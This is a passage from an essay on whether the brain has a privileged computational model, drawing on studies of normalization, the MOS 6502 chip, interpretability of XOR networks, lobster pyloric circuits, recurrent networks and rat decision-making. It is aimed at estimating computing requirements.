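Suppose one neuron responds to vertical stripes and its only neighbour responds to horizontal ones. Let each neuron's drive equal the contrast of its preferred stripes in per cent, with *γ* = 100 spikes per second, *σ* = 10 and *n* = 2. Vertical stripes at 10% contrast make the first neuron fire at 100 × 100/(100 + 100), or 50 spikes per second. Doubling the contrast raises the rate to 80, and doubling it again raises it only to 94. Adding horizontal stripes at 20% contrast to the original 10% vertical stripes lowers the rate from 50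 to about 17, although horizontal stripes do not drive this neuron. Neuroscientists have recorded both the levelling off and the suppression in the visual cortex.

Several mechanisms can produce roughly this result. Neighbouring neurons can open channels that make the neuron's membrane leakier, so that the same current changes its voltage less. Synapses can run short of neurotransmitter when they are busy. In the fruit fly, inhibitory cells act on the incoming axons and reduce how much transmitter those axons release. Chirimuuta has used this variety to argue that some explanations in neuroscience do not depend on mechanisms. For example, many circuits may normalize because normalization encodes information efficiently, and the details of leaky membranes or depleted synapses would not help explain why they do.

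The mechanisms are still competing explanations of normalization in any particular circuit. A drug that blocks inhibition should weaken normalization greatly if neighbouring inhibitory neurons cause it, but less if synaptic fatigue does. A researcher who has the right equation can therefore still mispredict the drug's effect by assuming the wrong mechanism.

The choice also affects the number of operations. Consider a group of 1,000 neurons that all normalize one another. A program using the equation squares 1,000 drives, adds them up and rescales each one, which takes about 3,000 operations. Doing this every millisecond takes about 3 million FLOP/s. Now suppose each neuron inhibits all the others through its own synapses. Simulating these million or so synapses, with ten operations each per millisecond, takes about 10 billion FLOP/s, over 3,000 times as many. The equation is enough if the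 task depends only on the final firing rates, but the more detailed simulation might be necessary if the task also depends on how the neurons reach those rates.

### The demand for a mechanism

In 2011, the philosophers of science David Kaplan and Carl Craver proposed that a model explains a system's behaviour only if it maps onto the mechanism that produces that behaviour. Under their model-to-mechanism-mapping requirement, or 3M, the model's variables must correspond to parts, activities or properties of the mechanism, and the mathematical relations between the variables must correspond to causal relations between those parts. An equation that predicts a neuron's firing without meeting this requirement is useful, but on their view it describes the firing without explaining it.

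Critics have offered counterexamples. Ross, in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, discusses mathematical models that leave out the details of a neuron's ion channels. She argues that this omission lets them explain why neurons with different channels behave alike. Weiskopf argues in *Models and Mechanisms in Psychological Explanation* that some psychological models, including models of object recognition, can meet the usual standards for explanation without describing a mechanism. Brun concludes in *How do Computational Models in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences Explain?* that many accounts of computational explanation can satisfy the same criteria as causal explanation, but some cannot.

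Kaplan and Craver's requirement doesn't by itself determine a single best model. A model of ion channels and a model of a whole circuit can both meet it, and neither has to include every detail. But Kaplan suggested that, other things being equal, a more accurate and detailed model explains better. If we add this principle, the highest-ranked model contains everything in the brain that affects the behaviour. This would be the mechanists' best candidate for a privileged model. But it would be a poor guide to the computing power a task requires, because a program can perform the task without reproducing everything that affects how a brain performs it.

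Mechanists can also relax the requirement. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) describes the worry that 3M requires too direct a match between the parts of a model and the parts of a brain. Cao and Daniel Yamins, a neuroscientist and computer scientist at Stanford, responded with a version called 3M++. They require a model that is abstract but detailed enough to run, and they compare it with a brain as they would compare two brains. Neurons in two people don't match one to one, as Eliasmith also pointed out, so demanding a closer match from a model would be unreasonable. Their main example is a many-layered artificial network that recognises objects, which they treat as a mechanistic model of part of the primate visual system.

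### Harder tasks and fewer solutions

Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, also propose a "contravariance principle" that could make task performance evidence about mechanism. As a task gets harder, the possible solutions become fewer and more alike, so two systems that can both do it probably work in similar ways. For example, many different networks can tell a bright picture from a dark one, but far fewer networks of the same size can name thousands of kinds of object from any angle and in any light. Human-level performance on every cognitive task would be extremely hard, so the principle should hold there if it holds anywhere.

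Cao's defence of this argument is consistent with her earlier comment to Carlsmith that the brain has no privileged description. She had also told him that a modeller must first choose an input-output relation, and the principle only applies after someone has chosen a task and limited the size of the network.

The original argument was informal, but *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) proves a version of it for layered artificial networks. It distinguishes two ways networks can be alike. Suppose a layer of network A has two units with values *x* and *y*, and the matching layer of network B has units with values *x* + *y* and *x* − *y*. Adding and subtracting converts either pair into the other, so the layers are weakly aligned. They would be strongly aligned if each unit in A matched a unit in B, apart from a change of scale.

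They prove that if a task is hard enough, weak alignment in two neighbouring layers implies strong alignment in the earlier layer. In many networks, each unit passes on a positive value unchanged and replaces a negative value with zero. After this step, network A has lost the negative values of *x* and *y*, while network B has lost those of *x* + *y* and *x* − *y*. In general, adding and rescaling can no longer convert one set into the other. So if the networks are still weakly aligned in the next layer, their units must have matched individually in the earlier one. This holds only for units that the task uses, meaning that inputs drive their values across zero and the next layer depends on the result.

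Yamins and Nayebi measure a task's difficulty by *m*, the smallest number of units a layer must use for the network to perform the task within a given error. If the layer has *d* units, the theorem guarantees that at least *m*/*d* of them match. With *m* = 80 and *d* = 100, at least 80% match. If *d* is 1,000 instead, the guarantee falls to 8%, because the other units may be spare.

A second group of theorems shows that if two such networks are weakly aligned in just their last layer, the alignment spreads back through the earlier layers. The two researchers call this "zippering". They conclude that artificial networks and brains have probably converged because hard tasks have few minimal solutions.

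This applies to brains only if they are close to minimal, which evolution doesn't guarantee. Levenstein and colleagues give the example of the eye. In mammals, the nerve fibres leave the retina on the side facing the light, so they must pass back through it, which creates a blind spot. Octopuses have similar eyes with lenses, but their retinas face the other way and they have no blind spot.

The theorems also compare networks with similar layered designs, built from simple units, whereas real neurons send spikes and have many feedback connections. Researchers usually compare a network with a brain by predicting each recorded brain signal from a weighted sum of many units in the network, so a good match does not establish that one unit corresponds to one neuron. If convergence occurs, we may learn from it which features of a picture a brain area represents but still not know how many operations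 to assign to a synapse. Experiments have found both convergence and differences between systems that perform the same task, so we need evidence to determine how far the principle extends.

### Ranking models by task performance

Carlsmith's purpose, human-level task performance, rules out many models. Neither a short equation for reaction times nor a simulation of one synapse can write software, for example. But this purpose doesn't rank the models that remain. If a simulation of every molecule in the brain and a program that needs far less computation could each do everything a person can do, both would qualify, and the simulation's extra detail would not rank it higher.

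Models could be ranked by how well they perform, but one may be better at recognising faces and another at mathematics, so the problem of conflicting goals recurs within a single purpose. Setting a minimum standard for every task avoids this problem, but it again produces a list of models that pass, without ranking them.

Another way to rank models is to prefer the one that uses the fewest operations. For a fixed set of tasks, time limits and permitted errors, there must be a lowest number, although two programs might share it. But studying the brain might not reveal that number, just as studying the optics of the sealed box would not reveal the fast Fourier transform. A machine with an enormous memory could even look up stored answers instead of calculating them, though Carlsmith excludes such extreme cases. Paul Christiano, a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, told Carlsmith that he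 expected the brain to devote most of its resources to some tasks that it performs almost as efficiently as possible. If so, the brain's methods would help us estimate the minimum. Carlsmith did not investigate the claim.

A modeller who instead prefers the model most like the brain has to choose a level of detail, and Levenstein and colleagues describe two common ways of doing so. Some researchers use the lowest level at which experiments support the details and the model still accounts for the phenomenon, while others use the highest level that accounts for it. Both groups may be trying to explain the same thing. Researchers can check the details of a lower-level model against experiments, but a higher-level model is easier to understand and to apply elsewhere. The lower-level model will usually simulate more, which requires more operations.

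The ranking can also depend on the available hardware. Eliasmith told Open Philanthropy that almost everything in his models also works when the components behave randomly, but the random versions need more synapses. He uses predictable components mainly because he can get large predictable computers, and he would probably switch if cheap random ones existed. His preference is reasonable, but it isn't evidence that the brain works predictably.

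Two models can differ in their parts and still need similar amounts of computation. When Eliasmith modelled attention, he needed more neurons than seemed biologically realistic, and he found that adding certain nonlinear operations in the dendrites would greatly reduce the number. He estimated that including these operations might double the computation. A factor of two hardly matters to someone estimating the brain's computing power to the nearest factor of ten, but knowing which version is right is important to someone studying how real neurons support attention.

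## Tests on machines and networks whose workings are fully known

When neuroscientists cannot tell which of two models is right, it is often because they can record only a small part of what a brain circuit does. In a computer chip or an artificial neural network, a researcher can read the state of every part at every moment, change any part and run the system again. Studies of these systems therefore test whether complete data would be enough to settle on one account of how something works.

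### A games console as a laboratory animal

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied common neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I computer and, in a nearly identical version, an Atari games console. The Visual6502 group had already photographed the silicon of several of these chips under a microscope and traced the connections between the 3,510 transistors, or electrical switches, in each. A simulation based on this wiring diagram tracks the voltage on every wire and is accurate enough to run commercial games.

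Jonas and Kording treated the chip as an animal and three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its behaviours. They recorded the chip while each game was starting up, not during play, because the simulation ran at about a thousandth of the chip's real speed and had no working joystick.

Jonas and Kording chose a processor because engineers know what a good explanation of one looks like. The 6502 fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it. The instruction might make the arithmetic unit add two numbers held in registers, small stores inside the chip. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. They wanted to know whether neuroscientists' methods would lead towards this description.

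They began with damage, which neuroscientists often use to find out what part of a brain does. They forced each transistor in turn to stay on and checked whether the chip could still draw each game's first frame. For 1,565 transistors this made no difference, and for another 1,560 it stopped all three games. A further 200 were necessary for two of the games, and 186 for only one. (These published figures add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.) The 186 belong to general-purpose circuits such as adders, but someone who didn't know how the chip worked might conclude that some of them were "Donkey Kong transistors".

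Jonas and Kording then counted each switch from off to on as a spike, and compared each transistor's spike rate with the brightness of the pixel the console had just drawn. A few transistors responded strongly to particular levels of brightness, much as some neurons in the visual cortex respond to stripes at a particular angle. But they knew that none of the five transistors they plotted was directly related to the pixel's brightness. The pattern probably came from differences between stages of the game.

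Other results resembled recordings from brains. In a sample of 64 transistors, most pairs showed little correlation, but a model that treated the transistors as independent badly mispredicted how many would switch on together. Neuroscientists have found the same pattern in groups of neurons. The average activity in different regions of the chip had rhythms like those that electrodes pick up in the brain. On the chip, these rhythms were side effects of the computation.

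The researchers also looked for influences between regions using Granger causality, which tests whether past activity in one region helps to predict future activity in another. They correctly detected that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic, but in Pitfall they missed the accumulator's effect on the registers.

Finally, they recorded all 3,510 transistors at once and used a statistical technique to summarise the activity as a mixture of six signals. Some of the six closely followed the chip's clock, and one followed the signal that switches the chip between reading from memory and writing to it. These are real features of the chip, but Jonas and Kording recognised them by comparing the six with 25 signals whose purpose they already knew, and knowing that a chip has a clock explains little about how it computes.

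Jonas and Kording concluded that neuroscientists would not understand the processor with these methods, however much data they had. They recommended testing such methods on machines whose workings are known before trusting them on brains.

### Whether the chip is a fair test

Jonas and Kording accept that brains differ from processors. Neurons are noisy, work in parallel and have far more inputs than a transistor, and they evolved rather than being designed by a small team of engineers. But many of these differences, the researchers point out, should make the chip easier to understand. It has only a few thousand parts, one type of transistor and no randomness, and the researchers could manipulate any part they liked.

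The chip is harder to study in this way than a brain because a processor is a general-purpose machine. Every game uses the same adder, and the instructions that make Donkey Kong different from Pitfall are in the game cartridge, not in the chip. Searching for parts of the chip devoted to one game was therefore likely to mislead. Mammalian brains have far more specialised parts, as Jonas and Kording acknowledge, so a neuroscientist who damages one area has a better chance of learning what it does.

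The experiments were also crude. Drawing the first frame of a game involves many different operations, and the damage test recorded only success or failure. Jonas and Kording say they could have learned more by damaging transistors while the chip repeated a single arithmetic operation, but add that a task that uses only one operation in a brain is extremely difficult to find. They describe their study as a check on the "naïve use" of these methods.

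The main result still stands. Complete recordings and standard analyses were not enough to explain the 6502, and several analyses produced patterns that would have misled anyone who didn't already know how it worked. But the study doesn't show that the data were compatible with several explanations. The chip's workings could be identified from its wiring diagram, which determines how it responds to any program. Someone who knew what an adder looked like could find one in the diagram, and Jonas and Kording themselves say that better theories would have helped, because researchers would have known to search for adders.

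### Counting operations on the 6502

The number of operations we count in the same chip depends on the level at which we describe it, even though nobody disputes how it works. Carlsmith gives its original clock speed as about a million ticks a second. If we count one update per transistor per tick, the chip's 3,510 transistors make about 3.5 billion updates a second.

We can estimate the number of logic gates in the 6502 from its pull-ups. These are 1,018 transistors, separate from the chip's 3,510 switches, that each hold a wire at a high voltage until a switch pulls it low. A gate in this kind of chip usually has one pull-up, so the 6502 has roughly 1,000 gates. An instruction takes two to seven ticks, and the calculation below assumes an average of four.

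| Level | Calculation | Updates per second | Multiple of the instruction count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 3,510 × 1 million | 3.5 billion | 14,000 |
| Logic gates | about 1,000 × 1 million | 1 billion | 4,000 |
| Instructions | 1 million ÷ 4 | 250,000 | 1 |

The highest count is about 14,000 times the lowest. That ratio would be about 7,000 if the average instruction took two ticks and about 25,000 if it took seven.

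These updates are not FLOPs, and some take more work to reproduce than others. To imitate one instruction, a program on another computer has to look up what the instruction means, do the arithmetic and record details such as whether there was a carry. If that takes ten operations and simulating a transistor takes one, the ratio falls to 1,400. But a transistor can also take many operations. Carlsmith cites a transistor-level simulation that ran the 6502 at about 1,000 ticks a second on a computer that ran at about a billion ticks a second. Each simulated tick therefore took about a million of the computer's own, or nearly 300 per transistor.

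The 6502 also has no circuit for floating-point arithmetic, so a program needs many instructions to perform each FLOP. The number of FLOP/s the chip itself can perform is lower than any in the table.

The gap can be wider in newer chips. Carlsmith considers the V100, a graphics processor with about 20 billion transistors and a clock that ticks about a billion times a second. Counting one FLOP per transistor per tick gives 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, but the chip can perform only about 10¹⁴. Someone who understood transistors but not the chip's design could overestimate its capacity by a factor of 200,000. Carlsmith doesn't see how this person could correct the estimate without learning how the chip processes information. He also warns that a count can be too low if the person making it hasn't established that a model at that level could perform the task.

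Knowing a machine's design doesn't settle which model of it is correct, either. Carlsmith asks how many FLOP/s a computer would need to play Donkey Kong "the way the MOS 6502 does it". An engineer could copy every transistor, keep the logic gates but build them differently, replace the adders with ones that handle carries another way, or keep only the instructions. All these machines could run the game, and each would in some sense work the way the 6502 does. Carlsmith's phrase doesn't specify which parts she may change. A full description of how the chip plays the game covers all these levels, so she can't find the right one by asking for the correct description. The same difficulty affects any attempt to count the operations in "the brain's algorithm".

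A mechanist could still treat all these levels as parts of one correct model of the chip, but that model would not give a single operation count.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

The descriptions of the 6502 at different levels are all true at once, but researchers can find conflicting explanations of the same artificial neural network at the same level. A training program adjusts the strengths of the network's connections until the network performs a task, so nobody designs the details of how it works. Researchers then try to work out what algorithm it uses, in work called mechanistic interpretability.

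In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the field's own tests would pick out a single explanation. They trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two layers of three units between its inputs and its output, and each unit combined the numbers it received and passed on a result. The network was small enough for them to check every possible part of it.

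Méloux and colleagues considered only algorithms made of logic gates. An explanation had to specify an algorithm, match its gates to particular units in the network, and define which of a unit's values count as 0 and which as 1. Many such algorithms compute XOR. One checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, then outputs 1 if only the first is true. Another checks whether only the left input is 1 and whether only the right one is, then outputs 1 if either is true.

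Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as conflicting if they give different algorithms or locate the same algorithm in different places in the network. All the explanations have the same purpose and simplify the network in the same way, so the usual reasons for having several models of one brain circuit don't apply.

Some researchers start by looking for a circuit, a part of the network that still gives the right answers after they remove the rest. They then interpret each unit in the circuit as a logic gate. In the XOR network, Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that made no mistakes. These had a total of 45,543 interpretations that fitted their units' values, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

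Other researchers start with an algorithm and test whether the network uses it by swapping values between runs. Suppose a researcher thinks a certain unit computes whether both inputs are 1. She gives the network the inputs 1 and 1 and notes the unit's value. She then gives it 1 and 0, which should produce the answer 1, but replaces the unit's value with the one she noted. If she is right about the unit and the algorithm, the answer should change to 0. The proportion of swaps that have the predicted result is called interchange intervention accuracy. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms and accepted only matches with perfect accuracy, but they still found 159 ways to match an algorithm to the network, including some for each algorithm.

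Many of the interpretations may differ very little. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit from another XOR network. One unit in this circuit is least active when both inputs are 1, more active when both are 0, and most active when exactly one is 1. If a researcher counts the middle level as 0, the unit computes XOR. If she counts it as 1, the unit only separates the case where both inputs are 1 from the other cases, and its neighbour must supply the XOR output. This is the same ambiguity as in the three-voltage gate, except that here it arose through training.

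If the researcher counts the middle level as 1, she also has to decide whether the unit applies OR to two earlier units or copies one of them. These descriptions differ only for a combination of values that the earlier units never produce when the network runs normally. In an artificial network, she could try to decide between them by following Chalmers's answer to Putnam's rock, forcing that combination on the earlier units and seeing what the unit does. But swapping values between runs is an experiment of the same general kind, and it left more than one explanation with a perfect score.

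As Méloux and colleagues widened each of the two inner layers from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match with an algorithm, and none had exactly one interpretation of a circuit. The circuit totals are underestimates because they had to skip circuits that included most of the network.

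### Ways to narrow the choice

Méloux and colleagues trained networks of a fixed size to compute several logic gates at once. The number of explanations for a network fell as they added gates, up to four, and then showed no clear change. They had expected a network with more tasks to use fewer of its parts for each one. The result partly resembles Cao and Yamins's idea that harder tasks have fewer solutions, but that idea is about how many different systems can perform a task, whereas Méloux and colleagues counted explanations of a single system.

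Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that anyone should reject a completely different explanation only because it uses one more unit. Adding random noise to the inputs during training reduced the number of circuits but increased the total number of interpretations.

They suggest stricter tests. For example, an explanation might have to account for every state of the network and give a causal reason for leaving out any part. They also consider dropping the requirement of a single explanation, since someone who wants to predict or control a network may be satisfied with any explanation that lets her do so. An earlier dispute about swapping values was over whether such an explanation is enough. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues warned in 2023 that a swap can activate normally dormant pathways, so that a researcher gets the predicted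 result but misunderstands the mechanism. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that the explanations still let researchers predict and change what the network does.

Researchers can also restrict how they match a network to an algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) examines causal abstraction, the theory behind swapping values. Most researchers who use it assume that networks store information linearly, meaning that a weighted sum of the units' values is enough to read it. The paper argues that the theory becomes trivial without some such restriction, because a flexible enough formula can match almost any network to almost any algorithm. With non-linear formulas, even untrained networks with random connection strengths reached an interchange intervention accuracy of over 80%. Most of the structure came from the person doing the matching, as with Putnam's rock.

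Allowing only linear matches makes this much harder to do. But it assumes that networks store information linearly, so researchers will miss anything stored in another way. Neuroscientists make a similar choice when they use weighted sums to compare artificial networks with brains. A more flexible comparison might reveal a real similarity that a weighted sum misses, or it might produce a good match between systems that work quite differently.

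### From small networks to brains

The experiments on XOR networks show that complete access to a system doesn't guarantee a single explanation of how it works, at least under the tests researchers now use. They don't show that brains have the same problem. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that theirs are toy networks and that larger ones may behave differently, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger sizes should show why.

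They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. They could not search all of it, but in its last few layers they found 3,209 circuits that each reproduced those layers' part of the calculation. If the earlier layers contain even one working circuit, it can be combined with any of these, so the whole network has at least 3,209 working circuits.

In the experiments, larger networks had more explanations, and a brain is vastly larger than any network tested. But training a network on several tasks reduced the number of explanations, and a brain also uses many of the same parts for different tasks. The experiments do not show which effect would be stronger in a brain.

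The number of rival explanations is also a poor guide to how much estimates of computing power will differ. Running the whole XOR network takes 18 multiplications, one for each connection, and about as many additions. The 85 circuits are all parts of this network, so none takes more. A program that only has to give the right answer can compute XOR in one operation. The counts for all 45,543 interpretations would therefore range from one to about 40 operations. On the 6502, a chip whose workings are undisputed, the choice of level alone changes the count by a factor of about 14,000.

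## Circuits that reach the same behaviour by different mechanisms

Méloux and colleagues found thousands of explanations for a single small network. Neuroscientists also face the problem of degeneracy, which means that circuits with different components or settings can produce the same behaviour.

Circuits that produce the same behaviour by different mechanisms could still each have exactly one correct description, so degeneracy doesn't imply that no model of the brain is privileged. A pendulum clock and a quartz clock keep the same time, for example, but only the first does so by counting the swings of a pendulum. Degeneracy does make it harder to work out a circuit's mechanism from its behaviour. To show that several models of one particular brain are correct, a pluralist needs a different kind of evidence, such as the gate that computes both AND and OR.

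### The rhythm of a lobster's stomach

Lobsters and crabs have a small group of neurons, the stomatogastric ganglion, that controls the muscles of the stomach. One of its circuits produces the pyloric rhythm, a pattern of bursts that repeats about every second and a half in a lobster. The circuit has few neurons, and its normal output is easy to recognise.

The anterior burster neuron sets the pace by firing in bursts. Electrical synapses join it to two pyloric dilator (PD) neurons, which burst with it. These three neurons inhibit the lateral pyloric (LP) neuron and five to eight pyloric (PY) neurons. When the inhibition wears off, LP rebounds with a burst, followed by the PY neurons. LP goes first partly because most of its inhibition comes through fast synapses, while the PY neurons are inhibited mainly through slow ones.

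Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, simulated this circuit with three model neurons: one for the pacemaker group, one for LP and one for all the PY cells. Each had eight conductances, which measure how easily particular currents flow through the membrane. They chose five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY from a collection of almost 1.7 million model neurons, giving 150 combinations.

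They also varied the strengths of seven synapses. Four could have a strength of 0, 3, 10, 30 or 100 nanosiemens (a unit of conductance), and the other three, the synapses onto PY, could also have a strength of 1. That makes 5⁴ × 6³, or 135,000, combinations of synaptic strengths. Combining these with the 150 sets of neurons gave 20,250,000 circuits, and the team spent several months simulating and classifying them all.

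About four million of the circuits, or 20%, fired in the right order. To find the realistic ones, Prinz and colleagues compared 15 features of each rhythm, such as the lengths of the cycle and each burst, with recordings from 99 lobsters. They accepted a circuit only if every feature was within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average, and 452,516 circuits (2.2% of the total) passed. These included all 150 combinations of neurons. Six of the seven synapses could have any strength from zero to the maximum. The seventh, from LP to PY, was stronger than 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1% of the successful circuits, and it is weak in the real animal too.

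In a stricter test, Prinz and colleagues took one circuit with a cycle of medium length and found 633 that matched it to within 10% on all 15 features. Most of the synapses in this group still varied across the whole range. The team also plotted two circuits with almost the same rhythm in which every conductance shown differed by at least a factor of three.

Prinz and colleagues called their circuits "semi-realistic" and left out two types of neuron. They pointed out that a real circuit must also work when neuromodulators act on it, which might rule out some of the successful combinations. In *Models Wagging the Dog*, Nowotny and Rabinovich questioned whether a database of simulations can settle how much real circuits vary.

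Later models have also shown wide variation. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* used much simpler model neurons and found that seven of the 15 parameters spanned more than 94% of their permitted range, even among circuits with the same order of bursts and similar timing. Adjusting every conductance separately is harder, because the three-neuron model has 31 of them, eight in each neuron and seven for the synapses. Testing five values of each would require simulating about 5 × 10²¹ circuits. *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics* instead used a neural network to estimate which combinations of all 31 were consistent with recordings from a crab.

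Measurements confirm that real animals differ. *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance* (Marder, 2018) puts the variation at two- to sixfold for many of the properties that affect the circuit's activity. In *Compensation for Variable Intrinsic Neuronal Excitability by Circuit-Synaptic Interactions*, Grashow, Brookings and Marder (2010) connected living stomatogastric neurons to a simulated neuron through artificial synapses and found that the circuit could compensate for differences in the living neurons' excitability.

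Because of this variation, averaging across animals can give a poor model of a typical one. Suppose a rhythm required two conductances whose product was about 16. Animals with conductances of 2 and 8, or 8 and 2, would have the rhythm, but a model with the average values, 5 and 5, would have a product of 25 and might not produce it.

The lobster simulations do not show that any one lobster has several correct models. All 20 million simulated circuits use the same equations with different parameter values, so those equations could be the correct model of every lobster. The circuits also work in broadly the same way: a pacemaker inhibits two kinds of cell, which rebound at different speeds. Whether two circuits count as having different mechanisms depends on the level of description.

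### Making similar circuits behave differently

*Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* (2022) gives a general reason for degeneracy. A circuit has many more adjustable properties than its output has features, which means that many combinations of settings must produce much the same output. The paper adds that disturbing the circuit can expose hidden differences. For example, injecting current into one neuron can shift the timing of the others' bursts, and the size of the shift is evidence of how strong the connections are.

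Marder's group has tested neural circuits in crabs by changing the temperature, the acidity and the concentration of potassium. The circuits' rhythm survived large changes in every animal. More extreme conditions made it collapse, which revealed differences between circuits that had previously performed equally well.

*Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* (2025) started with 100 model circuits that had different settings but similar rhythms. The rhythms withstood changes to the synapses better than changes to the neurons' own ion channels.

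An experimenter can therefore tell apart two crabs whose circuits looked identical, whereas no experiment could distinguish the AND and OR descriptions of the three-voltage gate. Two crab circuits that perform the same task in cool water may not do so in very warm water, so whether they have "the same behaviour" depends on which conditions a researcher includes.

### Networks trained on the same task

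In a recurrent network, units send signals back to one another, so the network's state depends on earlier inputs as well as the current one. Neuroscientists train artificial recurrent networks on the tasks they give to animals, then study how the networks solve them for ideas about how the animals do. The networks are a much better guide to the brain if all networks trained on the same task end up with similar solutions.

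Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, tested this on three tasks. They used four network designs, two response functions for the units, three network sizes and four strengths of a penalty on large connection weights. They trained each of the 96 combinations from 30 random starting points, giving 2,880 networks per task.

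In one task, the network had to keep reporting the last non-zero value of each of three inputs, which were usually 0 but occasionally became +1 or −1. There are eight possible combinations of these values. In a typical solution, the network had eight stable fixed points, states in which it stays when no new input arrives, arranged roughly like the corners of a cube. Unstable points between them directed the activity from one corner to another when an input changed.

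Maheswaranathan and colleagues compared the networks in two ways. The first tested how closely weighted sums could match one network's activity to another's, and the results depended heavily on the networks' design. A trained network could resemble an untrained one of the same design more than it resembled a trained one of a different design. The second compared only the fixed points and the routes between them, and here networks of all four designs looked very similar. On the memory task, this second comparison excluded the fewer than 10% of networks that had an unusual number of fixed points.

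This partly agrees with Cao and Yamins's argument that tasks limit solutions, although remembering three values is not a difficult task. Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021), in *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks*, found more variety. Even networks with identical designs and training settings reached qualitatively different solutions, which fell into a few types for each task. Networks of different types responded differently to inputs outside the training range, so, as with the crabs, unusual conditions revealed differences between networks that had seemed equivalent. A network's internal activity only partly predicted its type.

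Ordinary training may also miss solutions that exist. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes a method for finding them. After training one network, researchers train another on the same task and penalise it whenever weighted sums of the first network's activity can predict its own. They then train more networks, penalising each for similarity to all the earlier ones. The resulting networks held information in patterns of activity that kept changing, rather than at fixed points, and sometimes performed better than ordinary networks under difficult conditions that were not part of training. The fixed points that Maheswaranathan and colleagues found in every design may therefore be due partly to the training method as well as to the task.

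Networks that learn the same behaviour by different mechanisms can still share some features. The networks in *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) learned to switch between fast and slow rhythms using several different internal structures, but in most training runs, the units producing the slowest rhythm formed a fairly independent group. Someone who trained only one network could not have known which of its features were necessary and which were accidental.

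These experiments are about differences between networks, and a researcher can check whether each finished network has fixed points. But in Maheswaranathan and colleagues' comparisons, whether two networks work in the same way depends on whether one compares the activity of individual units or the arrangement of fixed points. Both answers can be right, because these are different levels of description.

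### Rats that make the same decision differently

In the lobster, the variation was mostly in the strengths of components. Pagan, Tang and colleagues looked for variation in the computation itself in *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions* (2024). They trained rats to listen to 1.3 seconds of short tones, each high or low and played from the left or the right. In some blocks of trials, the rat had to turn towards the side that more tones came from. In others, it had to turn right if there were more high tones and left if there were more low ones. The same sounds could therefore require opposite responses, and the rat had to ignore whichever feature was irrelevant in that block.

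The theory behind the experiment treats the activity of all the recorded neurons as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. As a rat accumulates evidence, the point moves along a line called the choice axis, in one direction for "right" and in the other for "left". Between tones, it stays where it is. A tone pushes the point in a direction given by the input vector, **i**, possibly off the line. The network's own dynamics then bring the point back to the line, though not necessarily to where it started. How far it ends up from its starting position is **s** · **i**, where **s** is the selection vector, which describes the dynamics. (The dot means multiplying the matching entries of the two vectors and adding the results.)

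A rat can do the task if **s** · **i** is larger when a feature is relevant than when it is irrelevant. Pagan and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, any network that does this uses some mixture of three mechanisms. The example below has two dimensions, the first along the choice axis and the second at right angles to it.

| Mechanism | **i** when relevant | **i** when irrelevant | **s** when relevant | **s** when irrelevant | **s** · **i** |
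|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input changes along the choice axis | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 or 0 |
| Input changes at right angles to it | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 or 0 |
| Dynamics change | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 or 0 |

All three mechanisms let a relevant tone move the decision by 1 and an irrelevant one by 0, but they differ in where the brain can switch between tasks. If the dynamics change, the switch must happen in the area that makes the decision, but if the input changes, it could happen earlier, in an area that processes sound.

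When Pagan and colleagues trained 1,000 artificial networks on the task, most of them relied on changing the dynamics. Valerio Mante and colleagues had earlier found the same in networks trained on a similar task for monkeys, and suggested that the brain works this way too. But Pagan and colleagues could also build networks with any mixture of the three mechanisms, and each network's average activity looked like the animals'. The resemblance between trained networks and monkeys was therefore weak evidence about which mechanism the monkeys use.

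Pagan and colleagues measured the effect of individual tones to tell the mechanisms apart. If the input changes along the choice axis, a relevant tone immediately affects the animal's position on that axis differently from an irrelevant one. With the other two mechanisms, the difference builds up gradually. Recordings of 3,495 neurons in seven rats showed that how quickly the difference appeared varied widely from rat to rat, even though all the rats performed well. It also varied between the two features within a single rat.

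The theory predicts that this speed affects behaviour. If the difference takes time to build up, a tone near the end of the sequence has little time to influence the choice differently in the two contexts. Pagan and colleagues tested this by taking the neural measure from tones in the first half of each sequence and the behavioural measure from tones in the second half. The two measures had a correlation of −0.73, in the direction the theory predicted, but there were only 14 data points, two from each rat.

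These results are good evidence that animals can differ in how they make the same decision, but the recordings could not distinguish a change in the dynamics from a change in the input at right angles to the choice axis. The theory also uses a linear approximation and assumes the choice axis points the same way in both tasks, as it roughly did in these rats.

The theory allows only one correct mixture of mechanisms for each rat and each feature, so the experiment supports degeneracy but not the claim that one circuit performs several computations at once. Still, a single model of "the rat's decision circuit" would be wrong about some rats. One model may not even fit the same animal all the time. *Diverse and flexible behavioral strategies arise in recurrent neural networks* (2025) reports that in earlier experiments, mice changed their decision strategy within a session.

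### What a wiring diagram leaves open

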